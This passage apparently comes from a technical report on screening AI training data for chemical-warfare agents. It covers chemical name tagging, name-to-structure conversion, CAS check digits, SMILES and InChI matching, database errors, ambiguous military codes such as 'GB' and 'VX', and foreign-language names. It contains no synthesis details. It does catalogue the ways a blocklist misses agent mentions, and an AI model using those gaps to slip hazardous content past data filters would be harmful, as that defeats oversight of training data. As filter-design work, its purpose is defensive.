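The minimums follow from the formula for F1. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall cannot be lower than F1 / (2 − F1). For ChemEAGLE that is 0.957 / 1.043, or about 0.918. The best mention recall on these abstracts has therefore risen from about 86% to at least about 92%. But the CHEMDNER abstracts have been public for years, and the language models may have trained on copies that included the answers.

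Not every language model does this well. *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) tested how well models could find 58 kinds of biomedical entity, including chemicals, without task-specific training. The best GLiNER-BioMed model, a compact tagger, reached an F1 of 59.8%, while OpenBioLLM-70B, a much larger biomedical chat model, reached 36.3%. These scores are averages over a harder, more varied task, so they do not contradict the CHEMDNER results.

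Chemical names are also easier to find in abstracts than in most of the text a filter has to process. Islamaj, Leaman and colleagues (2021) note in *NLM-Chem, a new resource for chemical entity recognition* that taggers developed on titles and abstracts do substantially worse on the full text of articles, and they labelled 150 complete articles to help close the gap. Forum posts, scanned manuals and web pages are probably harder still.

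In one respect, though, these scores understate what a filter would find, because CHEMDNER counts a name as found only if the system marks exactly where it starts and ends. If a system marks only "nicotine" in "(S)-nicotine", that counts as a miss, but a filter would still get a hit. In *Chemical Entity Recognition and Resolution to ChEBI*, Grego, Pesquita and colleagues (2012) scored a learned tagger and a dictionary tool both ways on 40 patents. With exact boundaries, the tagger's F1 was 57% and the dictionary tool's was 32%. When any overlap counted, the scores were 77% and 70%.

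Taggers also score higher when they only have to decide whether a passage mentions any chemical. A patent tagger described in *NERChem* had an F1 of 87.2% on individual names but found 98.6% of the passages that contained one. Finding passages that mention one particular agent would be harder, because the tagger would have fewer chances in each passage to catch a relevant name.

### Turning a name into a structure

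Once software has found a systematic name, it can work out which molecule the name describes. The free program OPSIN does this by rule, and its host's annual review, *EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*, uses caffeine's systematic name as an example: 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione. Roughly, the conversion goes like this:

1. "Purine" supplies the skeleton, two joined rings of carbon and nitrogen atoms with numbered positions.
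2. "1,3,7-trimethyl" attaches a methyl group at each of those three positions.
3. "2,6-dione" puts a double-bonded oxygen atom at positions 2 and 6.
4. The program fills in the remaining bonds and hydrogen atoms and writes the result as a SMILES or an InChI.

The longer systematic name for caffeine given earlier describes the same structure. A filter that compared the two names as text would find no match, but their InChIKeys would be identical.

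The name "caffeine" has no parts that a program could interpret this way, so software has to look it up in a database. The tool in *How to crack a SMILES* queries several services, but only OPSIN works by rule, and the others rely on lookups. The databases also contain errors. Organisations that contribute to PubChem sometimes disagree about which structure a name refers to, and *PubChem synonym filtering process using crowdsourcing* describes a vote to settle it. Each contributor gets one vote, and at least 60% of the votes must agree.

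Conversion works well on clean names. By 2011, the commercial converter Lexichem could handle between 96% and 99% of the names in three test collections. But it produced structures for only 79.3% of the 17,563 terms that Sayle and colleagues extracted from the text of 50 US patents. Some failures were unavoidable because a general term such as "alkane" has no single structure. Lexichem produced structures for 85% of the names of complete molecules.

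Chen, Leung and colleagues checked 1,724 occurrences of 190 names from published reaction diagrams. Rules and database lookups gave the right structure for 87.5%. Most of the rest were 40 shorthand formulas, which the team handled with a separate table. They also gave 41 of the hardest names to seven language models. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 75.6% right, and at least 90% of its answers were chemically possible molecules, so checking that a structure is possible would miss more than half of its errors. A filter that relied on this check could link a name to the wrong chemical.

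Converting structures to names would not produce a complete blocklist. Naming software typically gives one standard name per molecule, but a molecule can have several valid systematic names (*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*).

Conversion can also be much faster than the customs tool. *Automated Tariff Classification of Organic Chemicals Using Molecular Fingerprints* describes running OPSIN on tens of thousands of names from a customs inventory. OPSIN took milliseconds per name in large batches but could not convert every substance. At five milliseconds per name, converting one name from each of O'Brien and colleagues' documents would take 24 days on one machine, compared with 26 years for the customs tool.

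### What a tagger adds to a list of known names

For chemicals already on a good blocklist, a learned tagger probably finds few names that the blocklist would miss. In the patents that Grego and colleagues used, about half of the 18,061 marked names referred to chemicals in the dictionary. The tagger and the dictionary tool found similar shares of that half, roughly 60 to 70%, but the tagger's precision was 15 to 25 points higher. Many of the dictionary's false alarms came from ordinary words such as "can" and "all", which its source database listed as synonyms for calcium and the sugar allose.

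A short blocklist can leave out words like these. For the ambiguous terms that remain, the classifier that follows the blocklist in a cascade already uses context, and it also assesses whether the passage is dangerous. A tagger only identifies chemical names. It gives water and acetone the same label as sarin, so a filter would still need a list or a structure comparison to tell which chemicals matter.

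A tagger or grammar is more useful for scheduled chemicals that are missing from the list, such as members of a family entry that appear only under a systematic name. The filter could convert each name it found to a structure, then compare structures as the NCCT does. Each step would lose some names. If the tagger found 90% of such names and the converter handled 85% of those, about 77% would reach the comparison.

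Running a grammar over a whole collection looks practical. In 2015, Lowe and Sayle estimated that LeadMine could process 3.5 million European patents on a desktop computer in a little more than a day. At that rate, 410 million documents would take about four months on one such machine, or a little more than a day on 117 of them. Most web pages are much shorter than a patent, so they would probably take less time. A large language model would need far more computing power and would have to come later in the cascade.

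The slower tools could also improve the blocklist before filtering starts. A developer could run a tagger and a converter over a collection of chemistry papers and keep every name whose structure matches a listed chemical. A chemist would then check the new names before adding them. Lowe and Sayle did something similar when they collected 2,969 terms that LeadMine had missed in the labelled abstracts. Adding terms this way raised LeadMine's recall significantly for a small loss of precision. They kept only terms that improved F1. A developer more worried about misses than false alarms could keep more terms and rely on the classifier to handle the extra false alarms.

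## How are CAS numbers, SMILES and InChI strings matched?

CAS numbers and structure strings have stricter forms than chemical names. A CAS number has a fixed pattern of digits and hyphens, and an InChI always starts with "InChI=". A SMILES string has no such marker and can be a single letter long. A filter therefore needs a different method for each, and a match on one can be much stronger evidence than a match on another.

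### CAS numbers and their check digit

CAS, the organisation that assigns the numbers, gives each one up to ten digits in three groups: two to seven digits, then two, then a single check digit. Debian's *casrn.py*, open-source code for checking the numbers, contains this pattern:

```
[1-9][0-9]{1,6}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]
```

The square brackets show which digits can appear in a position, and the curly brackets show how many times. The first digit can't be zero. In running text, a filter also has to check that no digit comes right before or after the match. Otherwise it would mistake the first part of the date 2019-12-07 for the CAS number 2019-12-0.

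The check digit lets software test a number without looking it up. Take the digits before it, starting from the right, and multiply the first by 1, the second by 2 and so on. The total should end in the check digit. For water, 7732-18-5, the sum is:

8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105

The total ends in 5, so the number passes.

This test catches every swap of two neighbouring digits before the check digit. Neighbouring positions have multipliers that differ by one, so a swap changes the total by the difference between the two digits. Unless the digits are the same, this difference is between 1 and 9, so the last digit of the total must change. For example, writing water's number as 7732-81-5 instead of 7732-18-5 gives a total of 112, which ends in 2 rather than 5.

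Some single-digit errors pass the check. A wrong digit changes the total by the size of the error times the multiplier, and the error passes if that change is a multiple of ten. This can't happen with a multiplier of 1, 3, 7 or 9. It happens with 2, 4, 6 or 8 when the digit is off by five, and with 5 when the digit is off by an even number. The second 7 in water's number has a multiplier of 5, so 7532-18-5 also passes, with a total of 95. Seven of the 63 possible single-digit errors in water's number pass.

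About one random string in ten also passes the check, because only one of the ten possible final digits is right. For example, the date 7 December 2019 passes when written as 2019-12-7. This hardly matters for a filter that searches only for listed numbers, since it compares the whole string. The format allows about a billion valid numbers, and the OPCW's database contains some 36,000 of them, so a date or part number will rarely match one by accident. The check is more useful when a developer wants to collect unfamiliar CAS numbers from text and look them up, or to find typing errors in the blocklist.

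A failed check doesn't show which digit is wrong. Sayle and colleagues listed nine valid numbers one edit away from the incorrect 7732-18-8, and only one of them was water's. Their software corrects misspelled names but not CAS numbers.

Although the multipliers count from the right, a program can do the test in one pass from the left. It adds each digit to a running total, then adds that total to a second one. For water, the first total goes 7, 14, 17, 19, 20, 28, and the second goes 7, 21, 38, 57, 77, 105. Only the last digit of each total matters, so a finite-state machine can keep track of both. Sayle and colleagues built the check into a machine with 4,779 nodes, far smaller than their machine for systematic names.

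### Patterns that stop too soon

The first group of digits in a CAS number used to have at most six digits, and now has at most seven. *CAS number*, an old encyclopedia entry, dates the change to about January 2008. *10-Digit CAS Arrives in January*, a trade notice in Perfumer & Flavorist, attributes it to the high volume of new registrations and places the extra digit at the far left. Code can easily retain the old limit. The slides for Sayle and colleagues' 2011 talk describe the first group as two to seven digits, but the pattern printed below that description accepts no more than six.

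A pattern like that now misses most of the registry. Six digits in the first group and two in the second allow just under 100 million numbers, and CAS now has more than 300 million substances, so at least two-thirds must have longer numbers. The best-known warfare agents almost certainly have short numbers, because chemists were writing about them decades before CAS introduced longer ones. The pattern would miss newer registrations, such as recently published members of a family entry.

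A short pattern can also return the wrong chemical. If it doesn't check for a preceding digit, it can skip the first digit of a ten-digit number and match the other nine. The check digit always reveals this error, because the skipped digit had a multiplier of 9, and nine times any digit from 1 to 9 never ends in zero.

Formatting causes smaller problems. Debian's code rejects 012770-26-2 because of its leading zero, but a database might pad its numbers that way, so a filter should strip leading zeros before checking a number. The same code can also restore missing hyphens. This is sensible for a CAS number typed into a form, but in running text it would make every number of five to ten digits a candidate.

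### Many SMILES for one molecule

SMILES represents each atom by its chemical symbol and usually leaves out the hydrogens. Letters next to each other stand for atoms joined by a bond. Brackets enclose side branches, an equals sign marks a double bond, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. The writer can start from any atom and take the branches in any order, so even ethanol, with three atoms other than hydrogen, has several valid strings:

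| SMILES for ethanol | How the writer got there |
|---|---|
| `CCO` | Started at the carbon end |
| `OCC` | Started at the oxygen end |
| `C(O)C` | Started in the middle |
| `C-C-O` | Wrote out the single bonds |
| `[CH3]CO` | Wrote out the hydrogens on one carbon |

Larger molecules can be written as far more SMILES strings. The caffeine string given earlier, `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`, describes the same molecule as `Cn1cnc2c1c(=O)n(C)c(=O)n2C`, in which lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings. A text search for one would not find the other. Some datasets deliberately include many versions. *Molecular representations in AI-driven drug discovery* describes how researchers generate several strings per molecule by starting from randomly chosen atoms, which gives a model more training examples.

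Software can reduce all these versions to one string, which chemists call the canonical SMILES. O’Boyle (2012), in *Towards a Universal SMILES representation*, and Heller, McNaught and colleagues (2015), in *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier*, describe closely related methods. In simplified form, they work like this:

1. Rank each atom by its element and its number of neighbours, leaving out hydrogens. In ethanol, carbon comes before oxygen, and the end carbon, with one neighbour, comes before the middle carbon, with two.
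2. If atoms tie, compare the ranks of their neighbours, and repeat until nothing changes. In 2-chlorobutane, a chain of four carbons with a chlorine on the second, the two end carbons tie at first. They separate at this step because only one of them is next to the carbon that holds the chlorine.
3. If ties remain, try each way of breaking them and keep the result that comes first in a fixed order.
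4. Start at the lowest-ranked atom and follow the bonds, using a fixed rule at every branch, and write down the atoms in that order.

For ethanol the ranks are 1, 2 and 3 along the chain, so the output is `CCO` whichever string the program started from.

Different programs still produce different canonical SMILES for the same molecule. According to O'Boyle, David Weininger created SMILES in 1986, and the ranking method that he and colleagues later published left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space. Weininger's company, Daylight, sold software that produced canonical strings but kept its method private. Other developers then wrote their own methods, which all differed and were not published. The programs also have no shared rule for which rings count as aromatic, and this determines which atoms are written in lower-case letters.

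O'Boyle proposed that every program take its atom order from the InChI software, which has a single free implementation. When O'Boyle tested this by shuffling the atoms of each of 1.14 million molecules ten times, the output stayed the same for 99.79% of the molecules. That test used only one program, and the proposal didn't settle the question of aromatic rings. Canonical SMILES still vary between programs. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026), a paper on splitting SMILES into tokens for language models, fixes the exact version of its chemistry toolkit, RDKit, because the canonical form depends on the toolkit.

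A blocklist of canonical SMILES would therefore mostly match strings that the same software produced. To find the rest, a filter has to convert each candidate string into a structure and compare structures, as the NCCT does for customs officers.

### When a SMILES looks like a word

A filter has to detect a SMILES string before converting it, and short strings are easy to confuse with ordinary text. SMILES writes ten common elements as bare symbols: B, C, N, O, P, S, F, Cl, Br and I. Any word in capitals that uses only those symbols could be a molecule. "I" is a valid SMILES for hydrogen iodide, and "COCOON" parses as a chain of six atoms. "CO" is methanol in SMILES, but it is also the formula for carbon monoxide and the abbreviation for Colorado.

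A filter could ignore strings below a certain length, or those without a bracket, digit or bond sign. This would remove most words but would miss small molecules with simple chains. Fragments of computer code and mathematics would remain, because they also contain brackets and equals signs. Many of these will fail to convert, and almost none of the rest will match a listed chemical, so they add computing time more than they reduce precision.

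Ordinary text cleaning can corrupt SMILES strings. Blocklist tools often convert everything to lower case so that "Caffeine" matches "caffeine", but this can change which molecule a SMILES string represents. Cyclohexane, `C1CCCCC1`, becomes `c1ccccc1`, which is benzene. Tools that split text into words at punctuation would also break most SMILES strings into useless pieces, so a filter has to look for them before it cleans the text.

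### InChI and its layers

IUPAC and the US standards agency NIST started the InChI project in 2000 to give each molecule one string that anyone could generate free of charge. The string has layers, separated by slashes. Heller and colleagues give an example for one form of tartaric acid, which occurs in grapes. After the opening "InChI=", its layers run in this order:

| Layer | What it contains |
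|---|---|
| `1S` | The version number, with S for the standard settings |
| `/C4H6O6` | The formula |
| `/c5-1(3(7)8)2(6)4(9)10` | Which atoms connect to which, by number |
| `/h1-2,5-6H,(H,7,8)(H,9,10)` | Where the hydrogens are, including those that can move between atoms |
| `/t1-,2-/m1/s1` | The arrangement in space |

The mirror-image form has the same string, but with `/m0` instead of `/m1`. Replacing atoms with heavier isotopes adds a layer starting with `/i`. A filter can therefore find every arrangement of tartaric acid, with or without heavier isotopes, by searching for the part of the string up to the end of the `/h` layer.

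Matching a long string this way depends on the text being intact, and page layouts often break long strings across lines. Heller and colleagues report that a search company told the InChI developers that no search engine could handle such a long string properly. The developers responded with the 27-character InChIKey, which is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a longer text. It consists mostly of capital letters and has no digits, because search engines tend to break words where letters meet other characters.

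Caffeine's key, `RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N`, has three blocks:

- The first 14 letters are a hash of the formula, connections and hydrogens.
- The next eight are a hash of the remaining layers, including stereochemistry and isotopes. Two more letters give the standard setting and the version.
- The last letter records whether the molecule has gained or lost protons.

Mirror-image forms and isotopically labelled versions of a chemical therefore share the first block of the InChIKey and differ in the second. Searching for the first block alone catches all of them, so a filter doesn't need a separate entry for each variant, as it would with CAS numbers. The OPCW's advisory board recommended the same treatment of variants for scheduled chemicals in 2016.

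*InChI in the wild* (Southan, 2013) tried this on Google with atorvastatin, the cholesterol drug sold as Lipitor. The full key returned 633 results and the first block 826. An image search on the first block showed deuterated versions of the drug, in which heavy hydrogen replaces some of the ordinary hydrogen.

The first block also suits simple software. A tool that splits text at hyphens leaves it whole, so a developer can put it on an ordinary blocklist as a 14-letter word. Converting it to lower case loses no information, and no ordinary word will match it.

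Salts and mixtures still need their own entries. The calcium salt of atorvastatin has the first block `FQCKMBLVYCEXJB`, while the drug itself has `XUKUURHRXDUEBC`. PubChem had 151 mixture records containing the drug, each with its own key. Keys don't help with entries for whole families either, because closely related molecules have unrelated keys. To test whether a molecule belongs to a family, a filter needs its structure, which it can recover from an InChI string but not from a key. In a test on about 39 million PubChem structures, Heller and colleagues' software recovered the right structure from the InChI about 99.95% of the time.

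An InChIKey can identify a molecule only if a database already contains that molecule's key. Many different inputs could in principle produce the same hash, so a program can't calculate the structure from the key. For the same reason, it can't repair a damaged key. If a scan changes one letter of caffeine's key, the result still has the right length and the right kind of characters, and the key has no check digit to show that a letter is wrong. A damaged InChI string contains more information for a repair, because its layers partly repeat each other. For instance, tartaric acid's formula has ten atoms other than hydrogen, so the connection layer must use the numbers 1 to 10.

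A filter with a list of known InChIKeys can recognize a listed key even when one letter in the first block is wrong. Two unrelated keys will almost never differ by only one letter in that block, so a near match is almost certainly the listed key with an error.

### When a database disagrees with itself

All of these methods require the right structure for each listed chemical, which a developer would probably copy from a public database. *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Kors and Muresan, 2012) measured how often the identifiers in five such databases matched the structures stored in the same records. The data were downloaded in March 2012 and included about five million records from PubChem. Every record had a stored structure, and most also had an InChI, a SMILES or a systematic name. The researchers used one program to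 convert the structures and identifiers to InChI, then counted how often each identifier gave the same InChI as the stored structure.

They repeated the comparison after standardising the structures in several ways. Ignoring stereochemistry made by far the biggest difference:

| Database | InChI | SMILES | Systematic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugBank | 98.2% → 99.8% | 98.5% → 99.7% | 90.0% → 96.2% |
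| ChEBI | 96.5% → 99.6% | 96.5% → 99.8% | 75.3% → 91.9% |
| HMDB | 89.3% → 98.5% | 37.2% → 98.3% | 55.7% → 84.8% |
| PubChem | 97.7% → 99.9% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 87.2% → 97.2% |
| NPC | none stored | 93.4% → 99.8% | none stored |

HMDB, a database of substances found in the human body, had the worst result, with SMILES that disagreed with the stored structure in 62.8% of records. Ignoring stereochemistry reduced this to 1.7%. A filter that matches the first block of an InChIKey gets most of this improvement automatically.

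The figures for names are too favourable, because Akhondi and colleagues left out identifiers that their program could not convert. In HMDB, it converted only 38.1% of the names. Most of the failures were steroids, carbohydrates and porphyrins (ring compounds like the one in haemoglobin). This matters less for warfare agents, because many are smaller and simpler molecules, though the toxins in Schedule 1 are complicated.

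Links between databases were even less reliable. The structures in linked records agreed 25.8–93.7% of the time. Ignoring stereochemistry raised the range to 47.6–95.6%. The lowest figure came from NPC, a collection of approved drugs in which many entries linked to several PubChem records. A developer who gathers synonyms by following such links could unknowingly add another chemical's names to the blocklist.

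The databases have changed since 2012, so the percentages are weak evidence of their present quality. The researchers' advice to start from one checked structure and generate the other identifiers from it still makes sense. They suggest that PubChem did well because it computes its InChI, SMILES and names from the stored structure. This approach doesn't work for CAS numbers, which CAS assigns and no program can calculate. The study didn't test CAS numbers.

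### How often these strings appear in text

CAS numbers are rare in prose. Sayle and colleagues found 324,821 of them among 251,311,877 chemical terms in 8.3 million patents, or about one in 770. Nearly 98% of the CAS numbers were in the long description section. The abstracts contained only 239, about one in 30,000 chemical terms, so tests on abstracts show almost nothing about how useful CAS numbers are. The 50 US patents that the team used to test name conversion contained no CAS numbers.

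By these figures, a search for CAS numbers would find fewer than 4% of the patents, even if each of the 324,821 numbers came from a different patent. The true share is probably lower, because a patent that gives one number is likely to give several. The short pattern may have missed some ten-digit numbers, but these had existed for only about three years when Sayle and colleagues gave their talk.

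Southan's searches give a rough idea of the open web. These are the numbers of Google results for atorvastatin in October 2012:

| Search term | Results |
|---|---|
| Trade name | 35.6 million |
| Everyday name | 8.9 million |
| CAS number | 65,000 |
| Company code | 10,600 |
| Systematic name, in PubChem's form | 2,060 |
| SMILES, in PubChem's form | 877 |
| InChIKey, first block | 826 |
| InChIKey, full | 633 |

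The everyday name had 137 times as many results as the CAS number, and the CAS number had 103 times as many as the full InChIKey. Google's totals are estimates and include near-duplicates. Only 201 results for the full key remained after Google removed similar pages. Atorvastatin was one of the best-selling drugs in the world, so sales and advertising pages probably inflated the counts for its names. A warfare agent would have different ratios, though the everyday name would very likely still have the most results by a wide margin.

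Scientific papers contained even fewer InChIKeys. Google Scholar returned one result for atorvastatin's key, an article that included a set of InChIKeys in its text. Many papers show a molecule only as a drawing, which a string search can't find.

*The IUPHAR/BPS Guide to PHARMACOLOGY*, a paper on a drug database, refers to more than 50 million InChIKeys in Google's cache, from a wide range of databases and other sites. Most of these molecules probably appear on only a few pages each. When Southan searched for the InChIKey of a major breakdown product of atorvastatin, the search returned three results.

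Nobody appears to have published a count of SMILES, InChI strings or InChIKeys in a web-scale training corpus. The search-engine figures are not a substitute, because a crawl covers only part of the web and developers' quality filters may drop pages that consist mostly of codes. A developer could easily get a useful estimate by searching a sample of its own corpus for "InChI=" and for the 27-character pattern of an InChIKey. SMILES would be harder to count for the same reasons they are hard to find.

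Structure strings are much more common in datasets for chemistry models. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) trained on about 100 million molecules from PubChem and 1.5 billion from ZINC-22, a library of molecules that suppliers could make to order. A name list is useless on a file that contains only SMILES, but comparing structures is easier there than in prose because every line is a molecule, so the filter doesn't have to locate the strings first.

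How such a dataset is prepared affects which strings it contains. The scaling study strips salts and neutralises charges, whereas *Where to cut, how deep* deliberately keeps both. A salt in PubChem could therefore appear as different strings in the two collections, even though both teams used RDKit. A developer who adds a set like this to a model's training data would need to apply the same salt and charge rules to the whole collection and to the list of scheduled chemicals before comparing them.

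## What goes wrong with military codes, trade names and other languages?

Military codes, like very short SMILES strings, appear mostly in text that has nothing to do with chemistry. "GB" is the code for sarin, but it also stands for gigabyte, Great Britain, the Game Boy and Guillain–Barré syndrome. "HD" can mean sulfur mustard, high definition, a hard drive or Huntington's disease. "VX" appears in product names, such as the Holden Commodore VX, a car.

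### What a two-letter code costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a collection of a million documents has 10 about sarin and 20,000 that contain its military code, "GB". Even if all 10 relevant documents use the code, a filter that matches "GB" has a precision of only 10/20,000, or 0.05%. It flags 1,999 irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

A filter that deletes everything it flags would remove 2% of the collection because of this one code. In a cascade, the classifier would have to process up to 20,000 more documents. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist sent about 8% of documents to the classifier, so an extra 2% would increase the classifier's workload by up to a quarter. A developer might accept that for one code, but probably not for every short code on a long list.

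Matching "GB" also adds little recall, because a document that uses the code for sarin will usually contain the word "sarin" as well. If nine of the ten relevant documents do, matching the code adds one relevant document and nearly 20,000 false alarms. VX is harder to leave out, because the code is also the agent's common name.

Chemical text-mining software normally discards such short terms. When Lowe and Sayle cut down PubChem's synonyms for LeadMine, they rejected every synonym of three characters or fewer. LeadMine accepts abbreviations that a document defines for itself only if they have at least three characters, a minimum Lowe and Sayle chose to comply with the CHEMDNER labelling rules. Both length limits would exclude all three military codes.

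LeadMine also matched "HeLa", a widely used line of human cells, as a formula containing helium and lanthanum, until Lowe and Sayle made it accept only formulas with more than two digits. They later added terms from the labelled abstracts, including short ones such as "AP5" and "ZIP". On the open web, "ZIP" is far more likely to be a file format or a postal code, so a developer would need to recheck a list tuned on biomedical abstracts before using it there.

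### Using the rest of the document

One remedy is to count a code only when the document also contains a second term. Suppose about 20,000 documents contain "GB" and ten of them are relevant, a precision of 0.05%. If "nerve agent" appears in nine of the relevant documents and in one in 500 of the others, requiring both terms leaves nine relevant documents and about 40 irrelevant ones, which raises precision to 18%. Requiring "toxic" instead, which might appear in all ten relevant documents and one in 20 of the others, would leave about 1,000 irrelevant documents and a precision of only 1%.

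The second term therefore has to be rare in unrelated text. A rule that accepts any two blocklist terms would flag an advertisement for a laptop with an HD screen and 16 GB of memory, because HD and GB are both agent codes. Requiring two terms also makes the filter miss documents that contain only one recognisable term, which will be more common when the text has spelling or scanning errors.

Term density, the number of hits divided by the length of the text, can show whether a chemical is the subject of a document or a passing mention. For example, five mentions of tetrahydrofuran, a common laboratory solvent, give a density of 2 per 100 words in a 250-word abstract but 0.05 per 100 words in a 10,000-word thesis chapter. A filter can calculate density separately for each chunk of a long document, so that one dense passage still stands out.

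Match density doesn't help when unrelated pages repeat a code. A price list for hard drives may have "GB" in every row, so it would score higher than almost any paper on sarin. Counting repeats can mislead even when a name is unambiguous. Sayle and colleagues found one patent that mentions the drug cyclosporin A 15,639 times. Counting the different terms in a document avoids this problem.

A third remedy is to link an abbreviation to its long form in the same document. LeadMine does this with an adapted version of a method by Hearst and Schwartz. For THF, it works roughly like this:

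1. The program looks for a chemical name beside a short string in one of several layouts, such as "tetrahydrofuran (THF)", "THF (tetrahydrofuran)" or "THF = tetrahydrofuran".
2. It checks that the short string could abbreviate the name. Working from right to left, it finds the F in "furan", then the H in "hydro", then a T, which must be at the start of a word.
3. If the string passes, the program treats every other "THF" in that document as tetrahydrofuran.

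Abbreviation detection can also rule out false matches. "cGMP" can stand for cyclic guanosine monophosphate, a signalling molecule in cells. If a document contains "current good manufacturing practice (cGMP)", LeadMine ignores every "cGMP" in it. Abbreviation detection improved LeadMine's F1 by 4.0 percentage points on the CHEMDNER test.

Military codes would fail the second step, because the letters of "GB" don't occur in "sarin". LeadMine handles similar cases with a list of equivalents. The list pairs "Hg" with mercury, for example, so LeadMine accepts "MeHg" for methylmercury. A filter could pair each military code with its agent's name in the same way.

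Linking a code to the agent's name would add little to document recall, because it works only if the document contains the name, which would produce a hit by itself. Linking is more useful to a filter that removes passages, because an author may define a code on the first page and use only the code after that. It also lets the filter count the code's later appearances towards term density without counting "GB" where it means gigabytes. For documents that never spell out the name, the filter has to rely on a second term.

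### When one name has several structures

Everyday names and trade names are longer than codes, but they can be ambiguous too. Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues (2015), in *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, measured how often one name pointed to more than one structure, using data from eight chemical databases downloaded in February 2013. Besides everyday and trade names, they included research codes, CAS numbers and other databases' record numbers. They removed systematic names by keeping only the identifiers that neither of two name-to-structure converters could interpret.

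An identifier counted as ambiguous within a database if it appeared in several records with different structures. The share of ambiguous identifiers ranged from 0.1% in DrugBank to 15.2% in HMDB, with a median of 2.5% across the databases studied. In HMDB, "Triglyceride" and "Triacylglycerol" were each attached to about 14,000 compounds. Both names refer to a whole class of fats, so neither has a single correct structure.

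Disagreement between databases was much more common. Among the identifiers that two databases shared, between 17.7% and 60.2% were ambiguous, with a median of 40.3%. An identifier counted as ambiguous here if the two databases gave it different structures, or if it was already ambiguous in either one. Much of the disagreement went away when the researchers ignored stereochemistry:

| Databases compared | Ambiguous shared identifiers | Ignoring stereochemistry |
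|---|---|---|
| PubChem and ChemSpider | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| DrugBank and NPC | 21.9% | 13.5% |
| HMDB and ChemSpider | 57.3% | 34.4% |
| NPC and ChemSpider | 60.2% | 45.1% |

The last column is more relevant to a filter, because a name still leads to the right documents when two databases disagree only about the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. The remaining disagreements matter more because, like faulty links between records, they can put another chemical's names on the blocklist. Manual checking made little difference. In a subset of ChemSpider that volunteers and staff had validated, ambiguity fell only from 0.7% to 0.6%, possibly because the checkers had concentrated on the structures.

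These figures don't show what share of matches in text would be wrong, because the researchers counted each identifier once, however common it is, and looked only for confusion between chemicals. For example, "AP" is a listed name for the antibiotic ampicillin, but comparing chemical databases would not reveal that it also means the Associated Press. A developer could accept a name only when several databases agree on which structure it refers to, then search for it in a sample of ordinary web text to see what else it means.

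A company can also use one trade name for several formulas. The travel-sickness brand Dramamine, for example, covers products with different active ingredients. How much trade names matter depends on the text. Sayle and colleagues found that in patents, the scientific names of 30 best-selling drugs were on average 9.3 times as common as their trade names. Only Cialis appeared more often than its scientific name, tadalafil. In Southan's web searches, however, Lipitor returned four times as many results as its scientific name, atorvastatin. Among scheduled chemicals, trade names probably matter most for those with large industrial uses.

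### Translating systematic names by rule

An English blocklist also misses most names in other languages. Sayle and Lowe (2012), in *Translating IUPAC-like Chemical Nomenclature to and from Simplified Chinese*, searched Google for benzoic acid, a common food preservative, in eight languages:

| Language | Name | Results |
|---|---|---|
| English | benzoic acid | 6,670,000 |
| Chinese | 苯甲酸 | 4,090,000 |
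| Japanese | 安息香酸 | 2,000,000 |
| Spanish | ácido benzoico | 439,000 |
| Russian | бензойная кислота | 310,000 |
| German | Benzoesäure | 267,000 |
| French | acide benzoïque | 179,000 |
| Dutch | benzoëzuur | 139,000 |

English accounted for a little under half of the total, though Google's counts are rough. The mix was very different in the patent database that Sayle and colleagues used, where 80% of the 12 million abstracts were in English and only 0.03% in Chinese.

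Software can translate systematic names because their parts have counterparts in other languages. Caffeine's systematic name is 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione in English and 1,3,7-三甲基嘌呤-2,6-二酮 in Chinese. The numbers are the same, and 三甲基 means "trimethyl", 嘌呤 means "purine" and 二酮 means "dione". A program that replaces each part with its English counterpart gets the English name, which a converter such as OPSIN can turn into a structure. By June 2012, LeadMine had 1,046 substitution rules for Chinese. It first mapped 166 traditional characters to their simplified forms, so one set of rules could cover both.

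Sayle and colleagues applied this kind of translation to patents. In one Chinese patent, their software found the name of a molecule built around a triazine, a ring of carbon and nitrogen atoms. It translated the name part by part and converted the translation into a SMILES string.

Translating a chemical name part by part, in order, doesn't always work because languages arrange the parts differently. The blog post *translating names of chemical compounds* (2013) gives the example of potassium bromide, which is one word in German and has its two parts reversed in Spanish. *Neural machine translation of chemical nomenclature between English and Chinese* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ethyl acetate, 乙酸乙酯, where the acetate part comes first and there is no space. "Ethyl" becomes 乙酯 in that name but just 乙 in ethyl alcohol, 乙醇. The ending "-ol" also has two Chinese translations,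 depending on whether the oxygen is attached to an aromatic ring.

*Foreign Language Translation of Chemical Nomenclature by Computer* (Sayle, 2009) describes how the commercial converter Lexichem translates chemical names. In an early test on clean names, Lexichem translated more than 250,000 names from English into seven other languages and back with 98% accuracy, according to an American Chemical Society release, *New computer program promises to be 'Rosetta Stone' for chemical names* (2009). A round trip is an easier test than translating what foreign chemists write, because a program that always used the same wrong Chinese word for "methyl" could still translate that word back to "methyl" and be marked correct.

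Xu and colleagues tested a rule-based tool and two neural networks on 7,441 Chinese names that their institute's analysts had collected from the literature and translated by hand. The rule-based tool produced an English name for only 59.9% of them. It often failed on long everyday names, partly because the names had no spaces to show where one part ended and the next began. The better network always produced a name, and 78% of its names matched the reference translation exactly, against 44% for the rule-based tool.

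A neural network's failures are harder to notice than the rule-based tool's. One network translated the name of a methyl ester as "7-oleic acid, diethyl ester", which looks like a chemical name but describes something else. A filter that compared this output with a list would find no match and let the document through. When the rule-based tool produces nothing, the filter can detect that the name needs another method.

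### Everyday names, alphabets and spaces

Rules for translating parts of chemical names don't help with everyday names, so a filter needs a separate list of everyday names for each language. Some are easy to recognise, such as those of the standard amino acids, which according to the blog post share a root in many languages and differ mainly in spelling. Others have nothing in common with the English word. Benzoic acid's Japanese name, 安息香酸, refers to benzoin, the resin from which chemists first obtained the acid.

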